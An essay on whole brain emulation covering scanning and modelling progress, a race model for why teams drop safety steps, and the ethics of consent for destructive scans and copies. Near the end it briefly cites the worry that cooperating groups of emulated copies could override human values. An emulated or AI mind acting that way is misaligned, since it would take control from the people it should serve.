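# Safety and ethics shortcuts in a race to emulate the human brain

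## What brain emulation requires and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer, using a model that reproduces the brain's outputs by reproducing the internal causal processes behind them. To make an emulation, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to recover its wiring, work out the rules its neurons follow, and run the two together, probably with a simulated body attached. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up a technical roadmap for the idea in 2008. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, and no state is publicly racing to do it, so any account of what a hurried programme would sacrifice is conditional. Such an account can still rest partly on facts, because researchers know most of the steps the programme would have to take and what those steps would do to the person or animal scanned.

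### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, adopts Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between an emulation and a simulation. Both match the outputs of the brain they model, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but only an emulation has to produce those outputs the way the brain does, down to some chosen level of biophysical detail. Nobody has settled which level is detailed enough. It might be whole neurons, parts of neurons, or individual molecules.

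A large language model trained on one person's diary picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary holds far less information than the full state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. For the same reason, fluent conversation in someone's manner is weak evidence that a model is an emulation of that person.

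A system can also qualify as a brain emulation without being a good one. Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches its original in both internal activity and behaviour. It comes in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat it separately from their criteria for a minimal brain emulation.

### Recording and scanning

Researchers first record activity in a living brain to learn which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. They use either implanted electrodes or fluorescent proteins that light up under a microscope when a cell is active. Some of the recordings help set the model's parameters. Researchers hold back others for validation, which means testing the finished emulation against measurements that were not used to build it.

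No experiment has yet recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with some 300 of them. The recordings last minutes to hours, and the usual optical method takes between 1 and 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 survey, estimates in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that recording a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion samples a second, or 200 for each of its 86 billion neurons. The largest optical recordings take about 20 million samples a second, following about a million mouse neurons some 20 times a second each. A project to emulate a human brain would have to infer most of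 the brain's activity from its structure.

The scan has to map that structure as a connectome, which records which neurons connect to which, and through what synapses. Telling individual synapses apart takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, and the methods that reach it on a useful scale all start by fixing the brain chemically, which ends its biological life. One method then stains the tissue with heavy metals, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick and images each slice with an electron microscope. Expansion microscopy instead soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it about twentyfold. A 15-nanometre detail becomes 300 nanometres across, large enough for an ordinary light microscope, which cannot resolve much below 200. Fluorescent labels can also show particular proteins in the expanded tissue, which electron microscopy mostly misses. Software traces each neuron through the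 images, and people correct the tracing. X-ray methods may one day remove the need for slicing, but they also work on fixed tissue, and at this resolution only on tiny samples.

Scanners that are safe for living people fall far short of the resolution emulation needs. The best functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres. In the most thoroughly mapped piece of mouse cortex, a cube of that size holds about 120 neurons and half a million synapses, and the scanner returns a single value for all of them. Using smaller cubes weakens the signal until it is lost in noise. Light microscopy in living tissue resolves about a micrometre, which is still far too coarse, and scattering limits it to a depth of roughly a millimetre. At about 100 bits for each of some 170 trillion synapses, one person's wiring also comes to around two petabytes of data, and no known physical channel could carry that much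 out of a living head without damaging it. A better instrument might still be invented, but for planning purposes, a scan good enough for emulation is destructive and the subject does not survive it.

### Functionalization

Even a perfect connectome, the brain's wiring map, is not enough to run an emulation. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists what the map leaves out: how strong each synapse is, how much current it passes, how long it delays a signal, and the electrical properties of the neurons. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time.

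Fitting those rules to recorded activity has long been difficult because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. Laboratories would measure how pieces of tissue respond to controlled disturbances, image the same pieces down to their proteins, and train a machine-learning system to predict the responses from the images. The system could then be applied to brains whose activity had never been recorded. Training it would require large standardised collections of tissue measured in both ways, which do not yet exist. The researchers suggest testing the approach first on the retina, because its inputs and outputs are well understood, and accept that failure there would end the programme.

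The difficulty of functionalization depends heavily on the timescale. Fast dynamics, meaning how a neuron in a given state responds to its inputs, last milliseconds to seconds. The equations for them are decades old and reproduce the spiking of real neurons reasonably well. The main open question is how much detail to keep. A model that divides each neuron into compartments needs about a hundred times as much computation as one that treats it as a point.

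The update rules govern lasting change in the brain, and therefore learning, memory and mood. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and new ones form and old ones disappear over days to weeks. Most existing brain models include none of these changes. A human emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory.

Researchers know little about the rules by which synapses change, partly because scans detailed enough to study a synapse closely destroy the tissue. They cannot scan the same synapse in the morning and again in the evening to see how it changed. Neurons grown in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but the conditions are artificial, and rules that fit laboratory stimulation may not hold during a brain's normal activity. Drugs, hormones, sleep and stress also alter these rules, through chains of chemical reactions and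 gene activity that the standard models do not take as inputs. Kording and colleagues concede that a chemically fixed brain may not preserve all of this. Some of the relevant state depends on the cell's activity in recent hours, and some may vanish at death.

The most direct way to learn neurons' update rules is to grow neurons, stimulate them, destroy them at set times to read their molecular state, and repeat the process many times. At 2026 prices, a million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to 10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. The field would probably have to pay much of this cost only once, because people seem to differ more in their wiring than in their update rules, but it would have to pay for a new scan for each brain.

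### Running the model and giving it a body

Computers can now run models with as many neurons as a human brain, so size alone is no longer the obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, which works out to about ten hours of computing. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) went further, running a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen.

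Neither model is a copy of a particular person's brain. CerebroSim takes its wiring from brain imaging that gives only the likelihood that one small block of tissue connects to another, and the software fills in the individual synapses at random. To save memory, it can discard a synapse and regenerate it from a random seed when a signal arrives, which works only because the synapses never change and hold nothing learned. Feng and colleagues left out lasting changes to synapses because there was not yet enough biological evidence to model them at that scale. These runs show that a supercomputer can handle the signal traffic of a human-sized network, but they provide very little evidence about whether a particular person could be loaded into one.

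Estimates of the hardware needed for a detailed human emulation are usually given in H100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or around 200,000 H100s. Nearly all of those updates would be unnecessary, since neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it reduces the computation so much that memory becomes the limit, because the state of every synapse has to be held ready whether or not it is in use. A 2026 estimate based on this approach is that one emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, costing 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour. The top speed would be about five times real time.

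The lower end of that range looks optimistic. Storing three petabytes of synapse data would take 37,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each, so 10,000 would be enough only if each synapse could be described adequately with much less data. Schons also arrives at about 20,000 chips, but for far simpler neurons, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. Even so, the order of magnitude suggests that hardly anyone except a state or a very large company could run copies of a person.

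The last step is to give the emulation a body. A brain's activity depends on what its senses take in, which depends on how the body moves. The emulation needs software that turns light, sound and touch into signals on the right nerves, turns motor signals into movement, and supplies the hormones and other chemical messages a body would send. A body also lets researchers test the model by comparing its behaviour with the animal's.

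### The state of the field in late 2026

Complete connectomes, or maps of the wiring between neurons, exist only for very small animals. The connectome of the worm C. elegans dates from 1986, and researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. Models of the worm now crawl in simulated surroundings, but after forty years with the wiring map, researchers still have no faithful emulation. Schons blames a lack of activity data more than a lack of computing power, because a crawling worm twists too much for microscopes to follow, and recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons.

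Work on the fruit fly has advanced fastest. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male followed that also covers the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, which lets a modeller connect the brain to a simulated body. HHMI Janelia announced the male map in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), and the full publication came in September 2026. According to Live Science, it contains all 166,000 neurons. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a female brain-and-cord map in a simulated body without training it.

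The male map also prompted a series of online videos in which a "fly brain" played video games or traded cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the projects with traceable source code and found that most lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one admitted that the system had been overtrained on a single piece of music and made little use of its visual input. Mineault believes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

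No one has yet produced a connectome of a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published on 3 September 2026, calls the male fly's map the largest of any brain to date. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. At the time of the 2025 survey, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

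### Costs and dates

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years, given about 100 million dollars. If that succeeds, a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and a first human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse taking ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. The human figure also assumes that prices keep falling. Extrapolating from current equipment costs, Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars. The human emulation would be generic, assembled from many people's data, and Schons gives no date for the further step of copying one person's memories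 and character.

Artificial intelligence is far ahead of brain emulation. AI systems already do a wide range of intellectual work at a tiny fraction of what an emulation would cost to run, while fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A government that wanted inexpensive intellectual work would buy AI. Emulation would attract serious competition only if it looked feasible and offered something that requires a human mind, such as a particular person's knowledge or judgement. A crash programme to get a result before rivals do is most plausible in two settings. In the first, advanced AI makes emulation feasible by taking over the tracing, the modelling and the design of experiments, although Schons doubts that it could speed up the chemistry and tissue handling nearly as much. In the second, an international restriction on AI development leaves emulation as one of the few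 permitted routes to more powerful minds.

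## Why a race would tempt a programme to cut corners

Some steps in a crash programme to emulate a human brain would mainly protect other people. Staff would have to explain the scan to volunteers, test their methods on animals, look for distress in early emulations and observe finished copies before putting them to work. Each step takes time, and a rival might skip it.

### What counts as a shortcut

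A shortcut means dropping or shortening a step that protects the person scanned, the emulation or the public, in order to finish sooner. Working faster is not a shortcut if those protections stay in place. For example, a programme could scan a brain in three months instead of a year by buying four times as many microscopes and hiring four times as many technicians. This would cost more, but the person scanned would be no less protected.

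A closer case comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Laboratories grow batches of neurons to learn the update rules, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. If a computer simulation of the molecules could supply the rules, the programme could skip most of the batches and lose nothing, provided it still grew one to check the simulation against real cells. Skipping that batch too would be a shortcut that saved another one to three months, but the programme would then emulate a person using rules that nobody had compared with a living neuron.

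A shortcut differs from an honest mistake in what the team knew and chose. Suppose researchers label forty proteins in the tissue, find in animal tests that forty are enough, and learn too late that human memory depends on a forty-first. The subject has died for a useless scan, but nobody skipped a step. The same outcome would result from a shortcut if a colleague had proposed a test that would have exposed the gap and managers had cancelled it to keep to the schedule. Deciding not to find out whether a test was necessary, because the answer might delay the programme by months, would also be a shortcut.

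It is sometimes unclear whether skipping a step counts as cutting a corner. djbinder suggests that a cautious programme might validate its methods on monkeys, as well as mice, before scanning a human. Leaving monkeys out is a shortcut if they would reveal faults that mice cannot. But the monkey stage would protect the human subject by harming monkeys, so a programme could also have an ethical reason to omit it.

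### A model of racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of why competing teams drop precautions even when all of them would prefer a safe outcome. They designed it for artificial intelligence but say it also applies to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for all of them. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers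 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 both take every precaution, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 per cent, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and each gains by cutting further until both reach 0.5. At that point, a team that cut to 0.4 would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 it would expect if it stayed at 0.5. The teams therefore settle at a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and each expects half the payoff it would have had if both had taken every precaution.

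In general, *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in the example restores full safety, while raising the number of teams to five lowers safety to 0.2. Information also increases the danger. If both teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the risk of disaster rises from a half to two thirds.

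*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that real people, who do not calculate like this, may be no more careful. Pairs of players chose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more, but each one added to the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. This risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

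The researchers had predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that each player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. The players' risks fell only on themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more or less careful if someone else could be hurt.

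### Who pays for each shortcut

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team that cuts safety bears the full harm of a disaster, and only that harm stops it from cutting safety to zero. In a race to emulate a brain, much of the harm would fall on others, such as the person scanned or the emulation. Suppose that the winner in the two-team example feels only a fraction *k* of the harm it causes. The same calculation then gives a safety level of *s* = 1.5 − 1/*k*. Safety falls from the original 0.5 at *k* = 1 to 0.25 at *k* = 0.8, and a racer that feels two thirds of the harm or less takes no precautions.

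| Shortcut | What it saves | Who pays | When the racer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning someone who did not freely and knowingly agree | Time to find and inform volunteers | The original | Perhaps never |
| Running an emulation without validation | Animal tests and comparisons with held-back recordings | The emulation and anyone who relies on it | Within seconds for gross faults, after weeks or months for faults in learning or mood |
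| Letting test emulations suffer | Pauses to look for distress and change the model | The emulation | Perhaps never |
| Deploying copies whose values or sanity differ from the original's | Long observation before release | The public, the copy and in time the racer | After the copies are at work |

Poor consent could set the racer back, because the copy of a coerced person would wake up remembering the coercion and might refuse to work. But a racer could overcome a copy's refusal more easily than a prisoner's. Anna Salamon points out in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that a digital mind can save itself at a moment of peak productivity and later restart from there. A racer could likewise keep restarting a copy from a saved state and try a different approach each time, and the copy would remember none of the earlier attempts.

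Suffering in a test emulation would slow the racer even less. Engineers learn just as much from a run that exposes a fault in the modelled pain system if the emulation is in pain. That leaves only law, public opinion and the conscience of its staff to restrain the racer. Conscience does have some influence in this field. Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, says in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that researchers do not want to reach the heavens "on a pile of corpses". But a race weakens the restraint from law and public opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing to build AI encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but has much less hold between states. Both points apply equally to emulation.

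A broken emulation is useless to everyone, so even a ruthless programme has a reason to test, but mainly for faults that appear early. If the model gets the fast responses of neurons badly wrong, the emulation will probably fail within seconds and the engineers will have to fix it. Slightly wrong update rules are harder to notice. djbinder expects that an emulation with this fault would stay coherent but diverge from the original much as a person changes under long-term exposure to a drug, with altered learning, emotional control and personality. A race to be first ends with a demonstration, and an hour's conversation would not reveal a fault that takes months to develop. By the time it appeared, the programme would have claimed victory and might have put many copies to work.

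### What skipping a step would save

djbinder also gives a schedule, which makes it possible to estimate how strong the temptation would be. It assumes that advanced AI has already removed the delays that come from analysis and design, leaving only those set by chemistry and biology. Functionalization takes 3 to 12 months. Validation on a mouse takes 2 to 4 months, and so does the human scan. The stages run largely one after another, because a mouse emulation means little before the rules exist, and its results should decide how to scan the human.

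The stages take 7 to 20 months in total. djbinder's most optimistic total is about six months, but djbinder thinks the work could easily take more than a year. Skipping the mouse stage would save 2 to 4 months and reduce the total to between 5 and 16 months. That saving is a fifth of the long schedule and more than a quarter of the short one. If functionalization went quickly and the mouse stage slowly, skipping the mouse would save four months out of nine. The temptation would therefore be greatest for a programme whose earlier work had gone well and whose rival was close.

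The mouse stage exists because nobody can repeat the scan of a destroyed brain. The team might have missed a protein that turns out to matter, scanned one region too coarsely, or distorted the tissue while swelling it. If any of these faults ruins the emulation, the person scanned has died for nothing, and the programme must find another person and spend another 2 to 4 months scanning. djbinder estimates that a year-long human scan with improved equipment would cost about 4 billion dollars. The microscopes could be reused for a second attempt, but the labour and chemicals could not. A human brain has some 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so the same mistake on a mouse would cost far less.

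If only time matters, though, skipping the mouse can look sensible even when failure is likely. Suppose that the mouse stage and the human scan each take three months. A programme that goes straight to a human finishes three months early if the first scan is good. If the first scan fails and the second succeeds, it finishes no later than a programme that tested on a mouse first, because the first person scanned has taken the place of the mouse. With a two-month mouse stage and a four-month human scan, skipping the mouse still saves time on average as long as the first scan has a better than even chance of success.

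This arithmetic makes the shortcut look better than it is, because it assumes that one failed scan would reveal every fault and show the engineers what went wrong. Researchers can compare a mouse emulation with as many living mice as they like and try again within weeks or months. If faults turned up one after another, a programme without a mouse stage would need another human brain for each. Even so, the delay and expense might not deter a well-funded state that believed its rival was a few months behind. The strongest reason against the shortcut is the death of the subject, a harm the programme does not bear.

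### The case for hurrying emulation

Several researchers think the world would be safer if emulation came sooner, mostly because a less safe form of machine intelligence might otherwise come first. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises Bostrom's reasons for considering emulation a safer path to human-level machine intelligence than the alternatives. An emulation's behaviour should be predictable because people have long experience of other people, and an emulation should inherit human motives and values. Participants in a workshop the paper cites rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

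This argument requires emulation to arrive before very powerful AI, or soon enough afterwards to matter. The forecasts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) suggest that emulation will probably not come first, and that if it ever arrives, it is likely to be in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both. Trying harder may also backfire. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project that solved only part of the problem would mainly speed up AI.

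Even if these objections fail, the argument supports faster research much more than lighter testing. In May 2023 thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation. The meeting's report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), makes the strategy conditional on not introducing "other risks or ethical concerns". Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome suggested there that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years, but he still wanted experiments on simpler brains first. Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, in a talk on shortening the timeline, stressed the importance of validation data and testing. These are some of the people keenest on speed, and they had good reason to keep the tests, because emulations can make AI safer only if they have the values of the people they copy. djbinder, who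 doubts the whole strategy, thinks it quite possible that uploading would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, give a different reason for speed. If emulation arrives while computers are still slow, society can run only a few copies at first and has time to adjust. The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, similarly expects the least disruption if computing power is the last technology to mature, and the most if cell modelling is last. He therefore favours hurrying cell modelling most, scanning somewhat less, and perhaps slowing computer development.

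Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored the same idea by simulating 100,000 possible futures. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of them, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When computing power comes last, emulations of smaller animals show that the method works long before anyone can afford a human one, and only a few human copies can be run at first. When neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can be sudden, and there may already be enough computers to run enormous numbers of copies. Sandberg warns that the probabilities largely reflect the guesses fed into the model, but the difference between these two scenarios does not depend on them.

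The benefit of slower computers depends on how much sooner emulation arrives. djbinder uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later. At 20,000 chips for each emulation, the whole stock could run 2,000 copies at the end of 2026 and 5,000 a year later. If growth continued at that rate, research that brought emulation forward by five years would cut the possible number of copies about a hundredfold. Skipping a mouse stage of two to four months would cut it by only 14 to 26 per cent, and would remove the working animal emulation that warns the public in Sandberg's scenarios. The argument therefore supports funding research early but hardly justifies dropping tests at the end.

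Eckersley and Sandberg also argue, tentatively, for open research and open-source software, provided people can secure the computers that run emulations. If attackers can easily steal computing time, openness may make matters worse. Their argument for openness counts against a secret national programme, however fast it is. It partly conflicts with the race model, in which teams take more risks when they can see each other's progress. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and that lower enmity makes every version of their race safer. Teams could publish their safety tests and methods without announcing how close they are to finishing, although outsiders could probably infer some of that from the tests.

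Salamon's talk, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman, makes a case based on coordination. Emulations would resemble humans, so institutions could prepare safety measures for them in advance. Emulations might also take a longer view, since they need not age. If the leader in an arms race reached emulation first and ran its copies at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would give them 4,000 years of thinking time, which they could spend on making AI safe. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests that closely cooperating groups of copies might help solve global coordination problems, but warns that they could also override human values.

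The figure of a thousand depends on far more computing power than emulation needs. At djbinder's top speed of about five times real time, four years would become only twenty. The two to four months saved by skipping the mouse would become 10 to 20 months of work by copies that nobody had checked. Salamon's argument also depends on the leader using its advantage to slow down. A programme that won by dropping tests would have to behave quite differently once it had the copies, and it might still fear the rival behind it. Salamon is unsure whether anyone could make emulation come first, since the same research speeds up brain-like AI.

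The case for rushing tests is strongest when an international restriction on AI is in force but might not last, and copies of trusted people could help to make AI safe before the restriction collapses. djbinder models such a restriction as having the same chance of collapse every month. If it lasts twelve months on average and a programme with a mouse stage also takes twelve months, the programme has a 37 per cent chance of finishing in time. Dropping a two-month mouse stage raises this to 43 per cent, and dropping a four-month stage raises it to 51 per cent. But the copies must also work, and the advantage disappears if skipping the mouse cuts the chance of a sound copy by about 15 per cent in the two-month case, or 28 per cent in the four-month case. The first attempt on any mammal is likely to expose serious faults, so going straight to a human could easily reduce that chance by more.

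## Consent to a scan that destroys the brain

In medicine and research, consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, can understand it and make a decision, and decides voluntarily. A volunteer for the first human scan would be agreeing to die in the hope that a copy would wake up afterwards. Nobody could tell them whether the copy would be conscious, sane or the same person.

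### Information, capacity and choice

The programme could still tell the volunteer that the scan is fatal and cannot be repeated. It could also report how many animals it had emulated, how long it had watched them and what had gone wrong. Those animal tests would help estimate the risk of a serious fault, but a mouse cannot report delusions or missing childhood memories. A faithful copy of the volunteer would say it was conscious whether or not it was. No experiment could show that the copy was the volunteer, because a new person with the same memories would behave identically. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* likens the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

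People can consent to unknown risks, and some already have. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) cite as examples the first patients to receive animal organs and the people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project. They concede that nobody could list every risk for the first volunteer, and they want each volunteer to prove an understanding of the known ones. By this standard, an informed volunteer knows what the team knows and understands the limits of that knowledge.

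In a hurried programme, the volunteer should also know which gaps in the evidence the team could have closed by waiting. If managers skip the mouse emulation, the volunteer will have no evidence that the method works on any mammal. A statement on the consent form that nobody knows the odds of success would be true, but it would mislead the volunteer if the odds were unknown because managers had cancelled that test.

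Getting proper consent need not delay the scan, because the programme could find and inform volunteers while it was still learning the rules neurons follow and testing its method on animals. Skimping on consent would therefore save little time. The more likely motive would be fear that an honest account would put people off.

Many volunteers' capacity to consent would be in doubt. A healthy adult who offers to die may be depressed, and a team would struggle to tell whether the offer was a considered sacrifice or a symptom of depression. A dying patient has a clearer reason to accept, but pain, drugs or confusion may impair their judgement. Someone with dementia can decide well only early in the illness, when the scan would deprive them of good years of life.

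People who work on an emulation project may also feel pressure to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from giving DNA partly for this reason. Feygin and colleagues would bar everyone who works on an emulation project, and their families, from volunteering. The rule would matter more in a race, where an engineer who had spent years trying to beat a rival might offer their own brain to save a few weeks.

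### Survival, or death and a new person

Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive such a scan. On psychological views, a person continues to exist as long as someone carries forward their memories, character and intentions. If the copy does that, the volunteer has survived a very dangerous operation. On physical views, a person is a particular living body or brain. On that view, the volunteer dies when the chemicals reach the brain, and someone else wakes up remembering the volunteer's life. A few philosophers think there is no fact about whether the volunteer survives.

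Destroying the brain can make the volunteer's survival as a copy look more plausible than it should. A 2014 chapter, *Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods*, argues that whether a procedure preserves identity is separate from whether it is destructive. If a scanner left the brain unharmed, the volunteer could talk to the copy, and few people would say that the volunteer had moved into the computer. Killing the volunteer leaves no one else who could claim to be the original, but it doesn't change the copy. Defenders of the psychological view can answer that a person can branch, so that both the volunteer and the copy continue the same earlier life.

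A volunteer who asked whether they would survive the scan would get different answers from different people. In a 2020 survey, philosophers were asked about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. About 40 per cent called the result death and 35 per cent survival. People who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains for possible revival, are more hopeful. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 46 of them between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. Sixteen (73 per cent) at least leaned towards the view that an ideal emulation would be genuine revival, five leaned the other way and one was unsure.

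McKenzie and colleagues warn that they recruited participants through a biostasis conference and their own networks, and that people in these groups have financial and personal reasons to be optimistic. Several of the paper's authors run or work for organisations that preserve people or plan to. The sample is therefore weak evidence of who is right. It does suggest that a programme that let only enthusiasts brief its volunteers would give them a one-sided account of an open question.

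Who bears the risks also depends on which of the two kinds of view is right. If the copy is the volunteer, the volunteer may benefit, but may also wake to something worse than death, under the control of whoever owns the computer. If the copy is someone else, the volunteer risks only death, gains nothing, and passes the later dangers on to a new person. A consent form should describe both outcomes. The interviewer could also ask, "Would you still agree if you knew that you would die and somebody else would wake up?" If the volunteer says yes, their consent does not depend on a theory of identity. The programme should make sure that a volunteer who says no understands that they are betting their life on such a theory.

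### Consent on behalf of the copy

Even a volunteer who meets all three conditions may be able to agree only to the scan. The argument that they cannot also agree to the running of the copy has four premises:

1. A copy of a person may be able to suffer as that person could, so running it may expose it to serious harm.
2. Nobody may expose someone to serious harm for other people's benefit without that individual's consent.
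3. The copy cannot consent before it runs.
4. The volunteer's consent does not count as the copy's, because the copy is someone else.

If all four hold, nobody can start the first copy with valid consent.

The first premise requires only that suffering be possible. The third is hard to dispute, although a team could keep the exposure short by waking the copy, asking for its consent and pausing it if it objected. The second has exceptions. Parents create children who never agreed to be born, and guardians consent for patients who cannot, but both must act in the interest of the child or patient. A programme could therefore rely on a similar exception only if it expected the copy to have a good life and accepted a duty to look after it, which excludes programmes that build copies to do their work or to beat a rival to a demonstration.

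The main reply, which addresses the fourth premise, is that the copy will remember agreeing, have the same values and reasons, and feel that the decision was its own. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would by definition remain enthusiastic. The respondent expected a copy of someone with doubts to be unhappy on learning that it was a copy, unless the person had accepted that possibility beforehand. This is a good reason to choose volunteers who really want the outcome.

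The reply is weakest for a damaged copy, which most needs protection but may not remember consenting to the scan. In a short story in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth imagines a man who wakes as an emulation and cannot remember any event from his life. He starts to panic, and specialists adjust his circuits until the memories return. Hayworth means the story to be encouraging, but until the adjustment the man has no memory of agreeing to anything. A copy with worse damage might never recover that memory. Sandberg warns in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* that an emulation might have rights and still be unable to express its wishes.

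Copying raises a different problem, because a volunteer who consents expecting to wake up once may wake up a thousand times. Every copy will remember consenting, but most will be in situations the volunteer never pictured, perhaps assigned to a task or scheduled for deletion. Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, asked whether, if revival preserves a person's identity, it would be acceptable to revive the person many times and let the copies live side by side. Some supporters of emulation hold that each copy becomes a separate person at once, so ending it would be a death, while others think that deleting a copy may be permissible if its memories survive elsewhere.

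The first human emulation may be generic, as Schons expects, with no single original. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine thousands of people eagerly volunteering for brain scans, which a company averages into an emulation called Emma. The company erases her memory whenever she makes an undesirable choice, deceives her into believing she has escaped, tests her with betrayal and bereavement, and prepares special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes. Although the volunteers agreed to the scans, Emma has no memory of agreeing to anything, so the reply from memory does not apply to her.

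Even if the fourth premise were rejected, the programme would still need the copy's consent. If the copy is the same person as the volunteer, it is an enrolled research subject and may withdraw. If it is a different person, nobody has asked it yet. In both cases the team has to ask the copy when it wakes and stop if it refuses. The first answer has to count, because a team able to restart the copy from a saved state could otherwise keep asking until it agreed, or edit it until it did. An outside witness would need to hear that answer before anyone changed the copy, except to repair it.

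### What the agreement would have to cover

A signature under the words "I agree to be emulated" would leave almost everything open. A fuller agreement would settle at least the following:

| Term | What the volunteer and the programme would decide |
|---|---|
| Number of copies | How many may run at once and in total, counting restarts from saved states |
| Uses | What work copies may do and for whom, and whether the programme may sell them or give them military tasks |
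| Running time | How long each copy runs, and how fast compared with a living brain |
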